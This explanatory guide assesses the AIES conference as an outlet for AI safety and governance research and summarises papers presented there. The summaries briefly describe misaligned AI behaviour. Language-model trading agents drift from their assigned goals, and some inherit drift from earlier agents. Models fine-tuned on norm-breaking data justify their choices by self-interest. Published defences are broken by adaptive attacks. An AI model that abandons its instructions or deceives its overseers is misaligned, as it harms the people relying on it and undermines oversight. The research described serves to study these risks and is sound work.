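# The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society as a venue for AI safety and governance papers

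## What AIES is and how it chooses papers

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a peer-reviewed conference on the moral, legal and social effects of artificial intelligence, held every year since 2018. Two professional societies run it, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the latter through SIGAI, its special interest group on AI. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists submit complete papers, as is usual in computer science, and accepted papers are published in permanent proceedings.

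The programme centres on AI ethics, which is research on the moral and social effects of AI, especially fairness, accountability and present harms. AIES also publishes work on AI governance (the study and design of the laws, institutions and company practices that steer AI) and AI safety (research on preventing serious harm, up to catastrophe, from AI systems that fail, are misused or pursue unintended goals). Safety and governance researchers can also publish elsewhere, from workshops to online forums. Whether AIES suits a paper depends first on how the conference selects papers and what it requires of authors.

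### Origins and organisers

AAAI and ACM announced the conference in 2017. In ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, the organisers listed the concerns behind it: value alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to), biased data, regulation and job losses. They argued that only many disciplines working together could address these concerns, and they wanted to treat them "in a scientific context". AIES's *Steering Committee* for 2018 had five members: Subbarao Kambhampati (representing AAAI), Sven Koenig (representing SIGAI), Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Bobby Schnabel.

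Safety was on the agenda from the start. The first call for papers included "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" among its dozen topics, and the meeting opened in New Orleans on 1 February 2018 with a panel on the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who both presented papers there, wrote in a retrospective for the SIGAI newsletter issue AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018) that registration sold out at over 300 people. The organisers had placed the event just before AAAI's main conference to highlight the overlap between the two, and AAAI supplied the logistics. The meeting reminded Kuipers of his first big AI conference, in 1973, which was inspiring, with papers "all over the place" and often little connection between them. The sponsors listed in AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) included Google, Facebook and Amazon, as well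 as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with catastrophic risk.

The first three AIES meetings took place in January or February, in the same cities as AAAI's main conference. AIES met online in May 2021 and in Oxford in August 2022, with no AAAI conference nearby. The chairs' welcome in AIES's *Program Guide* (2025) calls it an "independent conference". The welcome doesn't date the change, but the schedule suggests 2021. AIES is now a separate event, but AAAI still handles much of the organisation and counts AIES among its flagship conferences on its registration page (AAAI, 2026).

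The publisher has also changed, from ACM to AAAI Press, which has published the proceedings since 2024. ACM published the first volume, edited by Furman, Marchant and colleagues (2018), and the menu on AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) links to the ACM Digital Library for 2019 to 2022. The menu's link for 2023 is empty, but ACM presumably published that volume too, since the list in AAAI's *Archives* starts with 2024. The proceedings have become long, with 2,944 pages in the first three issues for 2025.

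### Growth and acceptance rates

The program chairs' 2025 guide includes a table of submissions, acceptances and the number of researchers on the program committee, which reviews the papers, for every year so far. The acceptance rates and the last column below were calculated by dividing the chairs' figures.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Committee members | Submissions per member |
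|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 37.7% | 44 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 31.8% | 88 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 33.6% | 80 | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38.1% | 93 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 33.6% | 163 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 28.7% | 139 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32.1% | 219 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 31.8% | 690 | 1.1 |

The chairs write that the first meeting, in 2018, included 57 papers, but their table lists 61, and they don't explain the difference. Using 57 would change the acceptance rate only slightly, to 35.2%.

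Submissions stayed between 211 and 278 from 2019 to 2023, then more than tripled in two years to 748 in 2025, excluding a handful that the chairs rejected without review. The acceptance rate changed little because the chairs accepted more papers. The general chairs describe the 2025 selection as the most competitive to date. It had the most rejections (510), but the acceptance rate of about 32% was the same as in 2019 and higher than in 2023. An author with no other information can assume about a one-in-three chance of acceptance.

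Neither the proceedings nor the news coverage of the ninth meeting, held in Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026, includes a submission count. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026), a preview for the news site AIhub, lists the six paper sessions, which cover bias and discrimination, work and education, law and accountability, health and care, auditing and evaluation, and generative AI and human vulnerability. None has alignment or catastrophic risk as its theme, so a safety paper given as a talk would have had to fit into one of these sessions, most naturally auditing and evaluation.

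### One submission, from abstract to talk

The rules for 2026 are in AIES's call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. Authors had to register a tentative title and abstract on the submission website by 14 May and choose their paper's subject areas. The full paper was due on 21 May, and no authors could be added or removed after that date. Decisions were due on 16 July. AAAI published the proceedings on 11 October, the day before the conference opened.

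A paper may run to ten pages in AAAI's two-column format, including figures and tables. References don't count toward the limit if they contain only citations, so an author from law or philosophy who usually argues in footnotes has to fit that argument into the ten pages or drop it. Appendices go in a separate file that reviewers need not read, so a proof or robustness check that the main claim depends on belongs in the body. The chairs reject without review any paper that breaks the format.

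Review is double-anonymous, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. AIES welcomes papers that are already online as preprints, such as on arXiv or the social-science archive SSRN, but authors must not cite the preprint or any earlier version. A reviewer who searches for the title can still find out who wrote the paper, a weakness of double-anonymous review wherever preprints are common. Allowing preprints suits safety researchers, who often want to circulate a result months before any conference could publish it. The call for papers doesn't cover forum posts, so an author whose paper began as one may want to ask the chairs.

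Authors may add one extra page with up to three optional statements. An ethical considerations statement covers ethical questions that the research itself raised. A positionality statement describes the researchers' background and standpoint and how these may have shaped the work, a practice that is common in parts of social science but rare in machine learning. An adverse impact statement covers harm the published work could do, which is clearly relevant to a paper that describes, say, a new way around a model's safeguards. AIES wants weaknesses of method discussed in the main text rather than in these statements.

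Papers may not include text generated by a large language model unless it is part of the experimental analysis. For example, a study of jailbreaks can print the model's answers. Authors may also use a model to edit or polish their own writing. The organisers do not say where polishing ends and generating begins, and many authors in 2026 will have worked close to that line. An AI system cannot be an author or a cited source. If AAAI substantiates plagiarism, with or without a language model, it can retract the paper, bar the authors from its meetings and inform their employers.

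At least one author must present each accepted paper in person, as AAAI does not permit remote presentation. Acceptance therefore brings travel and registration costs, and some authors also have to apply for a visa. The 2025 chairs state that talks and posters carry equal prestige and that they sorted papers into sessions to make a coherent programme.

### Archival and non-archival papers

AIES papers are archival by default, which means the proceedings include them in full and they usually can't be published elsewhere. This suits computer scientists much better than philosophers, lawyers and economists, because the latter fields reward journal articles and many journals refuse work already published in conference proceedings.

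Since its first year, AIES has also offered a non-archival option for authors who want to publish the full paper in a journal. If their paper is accepted, they can put only a short abstract in the proceedings, with a link to the full text that they promise to keep working for at least two years. Reviewers see no difference, because a non-archival submission is a complete ten-page paper in the same format, and AIES expects it to be of publication-ready quality. The call specifies a one-page abstract, but in the 2026 proceedings such papers appear as two-page items with "Extended Abstract" in the title (AAAI, 2026).

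Authors may submit a paper to AIES while a journal is still considering it, as long as they choose the non-archival option and the journal allows it, but they may not submit one that a journal or archival conference has already accepted. The rules were looser for the first meeting, in 2018, when authors could submit published work if AIES published only an abstract. A workshop paper published in formal proceedings may be submitted as an extended version with substantial new content.

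Publishing only an extended abstract does not seem to count against a paper. "AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things", by Ting-an Lin and Linus Ta-Lun Huang, was one of the four best paper award winners in 2025, and it appears in the proceedings only in that form (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #AIES2025 best paper award winners!*, 2025).

### The topics that invite safety work

The 2026 call for papers includes "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems", a topic that would fit an AI safety workshop. Control here means arrangements that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals turn out to be bad. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. The call also lists value alignment and moral decision making, interpretability, safety in agents and robots, and the "governance, regulation, control, safety, and security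 of AI". It no longer lists "Human-level AI", which was a topic in 2017.

A topic list is weak evidence of what organisers prefer, since they can easily add entries. The paragraph about what they "especially encourage" is better evidence. They want work grounded in real deployments and institutions, ethical claims tied to a concrete legal or organisational setting, comparisons between countries, and writing that people outside the author's discipline can follow. An interview study of how companies run dangerous-capability tests would meet nearly all of these criteria. A theorem about an idealised agent would be within scope, but its author would need to explain how it relates to them.

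### Who reviews, and how

The program chairs come from a mix of disciplines. In 2018 there was one each for AI, law, philosophy and the economics of work. The four for 2026 are the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan, the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, the political scientist Daniel Schiff, and Mirko Tobias Schäfer, who works on data and media. The reviewers below them are split into two levels, with 42 senior members and 648 ordinary members in 2025. Membership is fairly open. Ericson, one of the two general chairs, posted the 2026 invitation, *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, to a mailing list for internet researchers and encouraged people to nominate themselves. A safety researcher who thinks the committee lacks people able to judge alignment papers can therefore volunteer.

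The chairs have published little about how they match reviewers to papers, whereas the chairs of the neighbouring ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency explain in FAccT (2026) how they weighed reviewers' bids, focus areas and expertise. AIES authors pick subject areas when they register, which is the only visible way they can influence who reviews their paper. The chairs use the early registrations to estimate the reviewing load and adjust the committee.

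The 2026 timetable also has no stage for authors to respond to reviewers, as many machine-learning conferences do. Authors therefore can't correct a reviewer's misunderstanding, which is a bigger risk when the reviewer may come from another field. For example, the call for papers uses "control" in two senses. Its list of topics puts the word beside alignment and oversight, but its opening paragraphs use "concentrated control" to refer to the question of who owns and governs AI. If a safety paper doesn't define the term, a reviewer may expect a paper on corporate power.

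AIES tells authors to write for a multi-disciplinary audience and to make their methodological commitments explicit. The prize-winning papers illustrate this. In 2025 Manish Nagireddy and colleagues won with a technical paper on guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's output for harmful text. They traced their bias detector's failures to the difference between using an offensive phrase and mentioning it, a distinction from the philosophy of language, and built more than 300,000 training examples around it. One of the 2026 awards went to Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah. As they told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, they gave ten language models the same sentences in four varieties of English and compared the words each model associated with the speaker. They set the experiment in housing, where earlier researchers had documented discrimination by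 telephone and where anti-discrimination law is strong, so that a lawyer or sociologist could see why a shift in word probabilities matters. In a philosophical paper, Lin and Huang sort the ways AI systems can sustain oppressive norms into three categories and name three features that make the effect worse, which gives an engineer something to look for in a system.

These are winners, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers treat an average paper. First-hand accounts of refereeing at AIES are scarce. Kuipers and Mattei write about the talks, as do two attendees' reports from Oxford, Unitary's *How diverse is an AI ethics conference* (2022) and AI and Faith's *Conference Report from AI, Ethics and Society*. The closest I found to an insider's complaint is about AI conferences in general. In AIhub's *How do you solve a problem like conference reviewing* (2024), a participant who has supervised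 reviewers says they often saw only a number in place of a reviewer's name, so they had no idea how far to trust the reviewer's judgment.

AIES had 3.7 submissions for each committee member in 2018 and only 1.1 in 2025. If every paper gets three reviews, a common number at such conferences, the average member had about eleven to write in 2018 and a little over three in 2025. A reviewer with three papers should have time to read them properly, but we can't tell from the ratio whether reviewers took that time or knew the subject. The committee grew from 219 members in 2024 to 690 in 2025, so at least 471 of the 2025 reviewers, more than two thirds, had not served the year before. Some will have been experienced reviewers from elsewhere, but an author with an unusual paper still faces more first-time AIES reviewers, who probably vary more in what they think the conference is for.

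## Safety and governance papers published at AIES

In its early years, AIES published work on the long-term governance of AI. It has since also published experiments on language-model agents and studies of how AI companies behave.

### Long-term governance, 2018 and 2020

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* at the first meeting, in 2018. The year before, China's government had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals suspicious of each other and makes careful public deliberation seem like a luxury. If countries or companies start to race, they have a reason to skimp on safety, and conflict becomes more likely. If one of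 them wins, it may gain a dangerous amount of power. They asked AI researchers to avoid the language of racing and to describe AI as a shared project instead.

A change of vocabulary may do little to slow the competition if money and military advantage drive it, and the authors did not deny that these incentives were real. Their case is stronger where each side is guessing at the other's intentions. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians' false belief in a "missile gap" favouring the Soviet Union helped to justify a large build-up.

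Governments have largely ignored the advice. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject that year in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that claims of a race between the United States and China for superintelligence went well beyond the evidence.

In *The Windfall Clause* (AIES 2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues addressed the danger of one company holding too much wealth. They proposed that AI companies promise, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The payment depends on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

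Suppose that gross world product is $100 trillion and a company earns $3 trillion in a year. An illustrative schedule with four brackets would work like this:

| Slice of annual profit | Share of world product | Rate | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $400 billion |
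| Above $10 trillion | over 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $409 billion, or about 14% of its profit. A company that earned $150 billion would owe only $500 million. The authors thought companies might agree to this because a profit in the trillions is unlikely for any one of them, so signing costs very little now, and it may earn goodwill from governments and employees. They also argued that American corporate law would allow it, because it gives directors wide freedom over charitable giving.

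The contract would be hard to enforce. By the time a payment was due, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it would have strong reasons to move its profits elsewhere or fight the contract in court. A tax would face some of the same problems, but a government can change a tax when companies find a way around it.

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. In 2019, before the paper appeared, OpenAI adopted a related arrangement that capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. That precedent is discouraging because very large profits were becoming easier to imagine at the time.

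Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also from the 2020 meeting, is about whether researchers should publish work that could be misused. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and critics had replied with a familiar argument from computer security that publishing a flaw leads people to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the AI community could not simply assume the same was true of AI research.

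"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would soon have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings in people who can devise a fix, if a good fix exists, and if it spreads easily. Disclosing a software bug usually meets all three conditions, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. Publishing a method for faking voices helps defenders much less, because no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and banks or families may need years to change how they check who is calling.

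The framework lists questions for a researcher to ask but doesn't specify how much each factor matters, so two people who agree on all the factors can still disagree about whether to publish. It also leaves out many effects of openness other than its effect on misuse, such as letting outsiders check a company's claims.

Leading companies did become more secretive. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety. Either could justify withholding the details, so it is hard to tell how much the security argument mattered. Public debate has since moved from papers to model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, and the question is still whether attackers or defenders gain more.

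### Testing models and checking companies

By 2024 there were widely used products to study, and safety work at AIES became more empirical. That year's best paper was *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. Companies and regulators had come to rely on it, and Feffer and colleagues asked what those groups meant by the term. According to the abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the #AIES2024 best paper awards* (2024), they examined recent cases from industry and surveyed the research literature.

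Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose (which was often vague), in what was tested, in the people, resources and methods involved, and in the decisions that followed. One company might pay crowd workers to type rude requests into an unfinished model for an afternoon, while another might give biologists months with the final product, and both could report that they had red-teamed their system. The researchers concluded that red-teaming is useful, but that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater". They wrote a bank of questions for anyone planning or reporting such an exercise.

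A survey of public material can miss good work that companies do in private, and the authors acknowledged that private red-teaming may be effective. Later research supports their caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. A good result against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

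Evaluation remained a theme at AIES. One of the 2025 best papers, by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, reviewed nearly 800 measures of AI's ethical and social effects. According to the abstract published by AIhub, most measures covered just four of eleven principles (fairness, transparency, privacy and trust) and assessed only a model or its output. Many came without guidance on what score is acceptable. Safety researchers face the same problem when they decide whether a dangerous-capability result should stop a release.

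*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway, Henning Bartsch and Marius Hobbhahn, is the clearest example of technical alignment research from 2025. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective as it works. The researchers gave language models a goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) and had them trade in a simulated stock market, where they came under pressure to pursue a competing objective. Because the researchers knew the assigned goal, they could measure drift from the agents' trades without relying on the agents' own explanations.

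Every model tested drifted to some degree. In the hardest setting, the best performer, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word). Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the text in front of the model got longer. This suggests that an agent with a long record of one kind of trade makes another of the same kind because it is repeating the pattern. If so, the result is weak evidence that models acquire goals of their own, though an agent that abandons its instructions by repeating past behavior can still do damage.

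Those models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They found that the newer models kept to their goal much better under direct pressure, but many drifted when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted. The second result is more worrying because companies now run large teams of agents that hand work to each other.

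*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scores sixteen companies on eight commitments they had signed. The Biden administration first announced the commitments in July 2023, and they cover matters such as red-teaming, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated content and protecting model weights from theft. The paper turns each commitment into specific criteria and scores every company on what it had publicly disclosed.

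OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that never describes it would also get zero. This matters most for the security commitment, since companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. The authors answered that a public promise is of little use if the public can't check it, and they recommended that future commitments require companies to report how they are keeping them. The scores reflect what companies had disclosed at the time of the study and shouldn't be read as a ranking for 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 used different criteria, but its results were similarly poor, and none of the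 seven companies it graded got better than a C+.

### Alignment papers from 2026

Benjamin Lange won the law and policy award at the Malmö meeting for "AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation", published in AAAI's 2026 proceedings. Much alignment research is about the relationship between a model and its user. Lange also considers the developer, who controls how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and how hard it tries to keep the user engaged.

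The law gives special duties to fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who hold power over someone else's affairs. According to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's notice *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Benjamin Lange* (2026), Lange argues that fiduciary theory covers AI assistants that people use over long periods. He uses the four classic duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour as criteria for alignment, ties each to a specific risk for users, and sets out the institutional measures that would follow. A duty of loyalty, for instance, would presumably count against a developer that tuned a companion app to keep lonely users talking.

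Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious problem for this approach in 2019, when they criticised a similar proposal for internet platforms. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a business that earns more when users stay longer cannot easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. Fiduciary duties also protect the client, so they offer less help when the user wants to cause harm. Lange's subject has a history at AIES. In the runner-up for best paper in 2024, Arianna Manzini and colleagues examined what makes a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate, and included users' emotional dependence among the risks.

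A more technical example is "Follow the Norm", by Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues. Its abstract appears in the Technical University of Munich's announcement *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference*. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained a little further) three open models with 9 to 12 billion parameters on everyday judgments about fairness and cheating. One version of the training data followed the norms and the other broke them. The researchers then gave the models difficult dilemmas and studied both their choices and their reasons.

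After norm-breaking training, all three models made different choices and justified them by self-interest rather than safety rules. A system prompt could suppress the pattern or bring it out, so a tester who tried only one prompt might miss it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues had already shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Nguyen and colleagues' models are small by the standards of 2026, and their training data was openly about cheating, so their result is less surprising. They add a way to trace a model's justification back to the norms in its training data, which they present as an aid to human oversight.

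The same group's other accepted paper, "No One to Blame", is closer to governance. It draws on the literature and 27 expert interviews to describe arrangements in which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, however hard the people involved try. It then gives 20 diagnostic questions for identifying these conditions and applies them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, finding 17 of the 20 conditions present. The questions need testing on systems that people regard as well governed, because they would be of little use if they found fault with nearly every system.

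### Safety's share of the programme

Safety and governance papers are a small part of the AIES programme. *The Program Guide* (2025) lists seven paper sessions and four discussion sessions, each with four papers. One discussion session was on alignment and one paper session was on risk management. The other nine covered power in the AI industry, new ways of describing AI, patients' autonomy and human rights, bias, vulnerable groups, datasets, relationships with AI, stereotypes and oppression, and the workplace.

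Even the two exceptions leaned towards present-day concerns. The alignment session, "Alignment with Whom?", had papers on diverse human values, combining many people's judgments, AI in the courtroom, and whether guardrails meet experts' expectations. The risk management session included a study of real incidents with generative AI and a proposal for reporting AI failures in finance. A safety researcher would have found both sessions useful, but neither had a paper about AI systems escaping human control.

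The goal drift and White House papers were both posters. AIES ranks posters equally with talks, and it had room for only 44 of the 238 accepted papers as talks. But a talk in the main auditorium also reaches people who came for something else, while a poster reaches only those who stop to look at it.

Some of the audience may be wary of safety as a subject. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who chairs UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, gave a keynote at the 2025 meeting on the future of AI ethics. In her abstract she called the shift "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk" worrying, and warned that ethics could drop out of debates about responsible AI. Reviewers may not share her view, but an author who presents safety as a replacement for ethics is likely to meet this objection.

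The safety papers accepted at AIES usually concern AI systems already in use and the institutions around them. AIES's *Poster Sessions* (2025) includes papers on analysing incidents with AI agents, a reporting system for adverse events, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. The 2026 proceedings, published by AAAI, include similar work, such as Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall's study of what developers fail to disclose when they update a model after release, and a paper that treats the ability to undo an agent's actions as a safety property. The final volume includes Lily Stelling and colleagues' interviews with experts about the promise and limits of governing AI through evaluations, and a paper by Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan on AI agents flooding government services.

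AIES also publishes more theoretical papers, usually linked to philosophy or social science. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi's 2025 poster was about what should count as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model by studying its internal workings. In a 2026 paper that AAAI lists as "The Forager's Dilemma", Majid Ghasemi and colleagues asked whether agents that police each other can keep a group aligned.

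No title in the 2025 programme mentions scheming (a model hiding its real aims from its developers), scalable oversight, biological weapons or human extinction, all central topics in AI safety. A paper may discuss these topics without naming them in its title, but a paper mainly about one of them would normally name it there. Long-term proposals like the windfall clause are also scarce in that programme. AIES doesn't publish its rejected submissions, so it's unclear whether reviewers are turning such papers down or researchers are sending them elsewhere.

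## How AIES compares with FAccT, workshops and forums

Two recent studies suggest that safety and ethics researchers rarely discuss each other's work or write papers together. An author considering AIES can therefore expect some reviewers to know little of the safety literature.

### Two studies of the divide

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics collection has 833 papers from AIES and 942 from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The safety collection has 1,780 papers from an earlier set of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

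A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration is how far it combines the concerns of both fields in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
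|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, leaving 163 in the other three groups. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume systems work better than they really do. Safety papers were more likely to discuss ethical concerns alongside their own or to build a shared framework.

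The 95.4% is weak evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can also score low because it has no reason to mention the other field. A paper on bias in mortgage lending, for example, has no particular need to discuss deceptive AI.

The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their agreement with the model was modest (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where convinced, so the later figures don't come from independent judgments. Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. If the model misclassified just 1% of that group, about 34 papers would belong in the other three groups, which is more than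 the whole confrontation group.

The study also assigns papers to a field by venue, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's AIES paper on mechanistic interpretability, for example, counts as ethics. Because the researchers pooled AIES with FAccT, their results can't show which of the two is more receptive to safety work.

The results on topics are more useful to an author. Moral reasoning was a subject of 31% of the bridging papers but only 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, but 20% of the disengaged ones did. The most common theme in the 163 papers was what safety evaluations can establish, which appeared in about three quarters of the papers from each field. An ethics reviewer has therefore probably seen arguments about whose values a model should follow or what a benchmark proves, but may need more help with a paper on adversarial training.

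Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who co-authors papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including AIES and FAccT, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 that were about safety or ethics. They labelled papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

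They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across camps counts against both camps' figures but only once in the total. For example, 1,000 collaborations within safety, 773 within ethics and 361 between the two would produce all three percentages.

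That sum leaves no share for authors with mixed records, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, so the 83.1% apparently excludes them. The figure is better read as the share among researchers who already keep to one field, and it makes the two communities look more separate than they are. The network also excludes anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the authors. Much safety research appears only in preprints or forum posts, which the study doesn't cover, so it could have missed both contact between the fields and further isolation.

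### The four outlets side by side

The table uses the latest available figures and dates. AIES's acceptance rate is from 2025 and its timetable is from 2026, while the FAccT information is from 2026 and 2027. The workshop column draws mainly on two workshops at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The forums are LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that safety researchers use.

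| | AIES | FAccT | Workshops | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 238 of 748 reviewed papers (32%) | 325 of 933 reviewed papers (35%) | Peer review, usually lighter | No peer review |
| Time to decision | 8 weeks | 7 weeks, or 20 with revision | 3 to 5 weeks | None, or a short wait for moderators |
| Time to publication or meeting | Under 5 months | About 7½ months | About 2 months | Often the same day |
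| Archival status | Author chooses | Author chooses | Usually non-archival | Non-archival |
| Length | 10 pages | 14 pages | Often 2 to 8 pages | No fixed length |
| Readers | Several disciplines | Several disciplines, practitioners and policymakers | Specialists | Safety researchers and interested amateurs |
| Feedback | Reviews, with no reply | Reviews, rebuttal and often a revision | Reviews and conversation | Public comments, if anyone writes them |

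Workshops are fast because their organisers require less of submissions. The organisers of the Trustworthy AI for Good workshop set a final deadline of 9 May and promised decisions by 1 June (*ICML 2026 Workshop*). The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers accepted submissions of work at any stage, with a deadline of 8 May for a meeting in July (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Both workshops were non-archival, so authors could still publish the same work elsewhere.

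Unlike some other workshops, AIGOV, a workshop on AI governance, publishes accepted five-page papers in its proceedings unless the authors opt out. Anyone who hopes to submit the paper to AIES later should opt out, because AIES would otherwise expect substantial new content.

A forum post is even faster, and a good one can draw detailed criticism from people who work on that exact problem. But a post may also get no response. For example, one question from 2022 about which papers to read, on LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page, has six points and no comments. Conference organizers, by contrast, ask at least one person to read each paper under review.

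### How FAccT differs from AIES

FAccT is the closest alternative to AIES, and the two have similar acceptance rates. They differ in how they handle promising papers with faults. AIES's chairs either accept or reject them, while FAccT introduced a revision stage in 2026. FAccT's chairs report that they accepted 109 papers outright and requested revisions to 304 others. They later accepted 216 of the revised papers, which made up two thirds of the programme.

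The revision stage should particularly help authors whose reviewers come from another field, since a misunderstanding is often easy to fix once the author knows about it. However, some authors who made every requested change still had their papers rejected. The chairs also acknowledged that some reviews lacked detail and that some reviewers stopped responding and had to be replaced. Reviewers had an average of 4.4 papers each, somewhat more than the likely load at AIES.

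FAccT's 2027 rules generally bar authors from submitting a paper that a journal is already considering, whereas AIES allows this for non-archival papers. FAccT also requires every author to volunteer to review. Unlike AIES, it offers a virtual option to authors who can't travel.

AIES and FAccT overlap heavily in subject. Of the papers FAccT accepted in 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluation, 78 about people's experiences with computer systems and 40 about power. Only 30 were mainly about law and policy, and another 30 about moral and political theory. Evaluation is also a strong theme at AIES, so a study of how companies test their models would suit either conference.

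AIES and FAccT differ more on long-term safety. FAccT's topics for 2027 include red-teaming, value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which study a system together with the people and institutions around it. But the call excludes work without deep engagement with the social side of computing, and work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". AIES has no such exclusion and lists control and scalable oversight among its topics.

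FAccT's rule is open to interpretation because the conference also welcomes foresight studies, and a reviewer could call a paper on losing control of AI either foresight or hypothetical. An experiment in which a current model deceives its overseers should pass if the paper discusses who would be harmed and which institutions could respond, but a formal model of a future superintelligence probably wouldn't.

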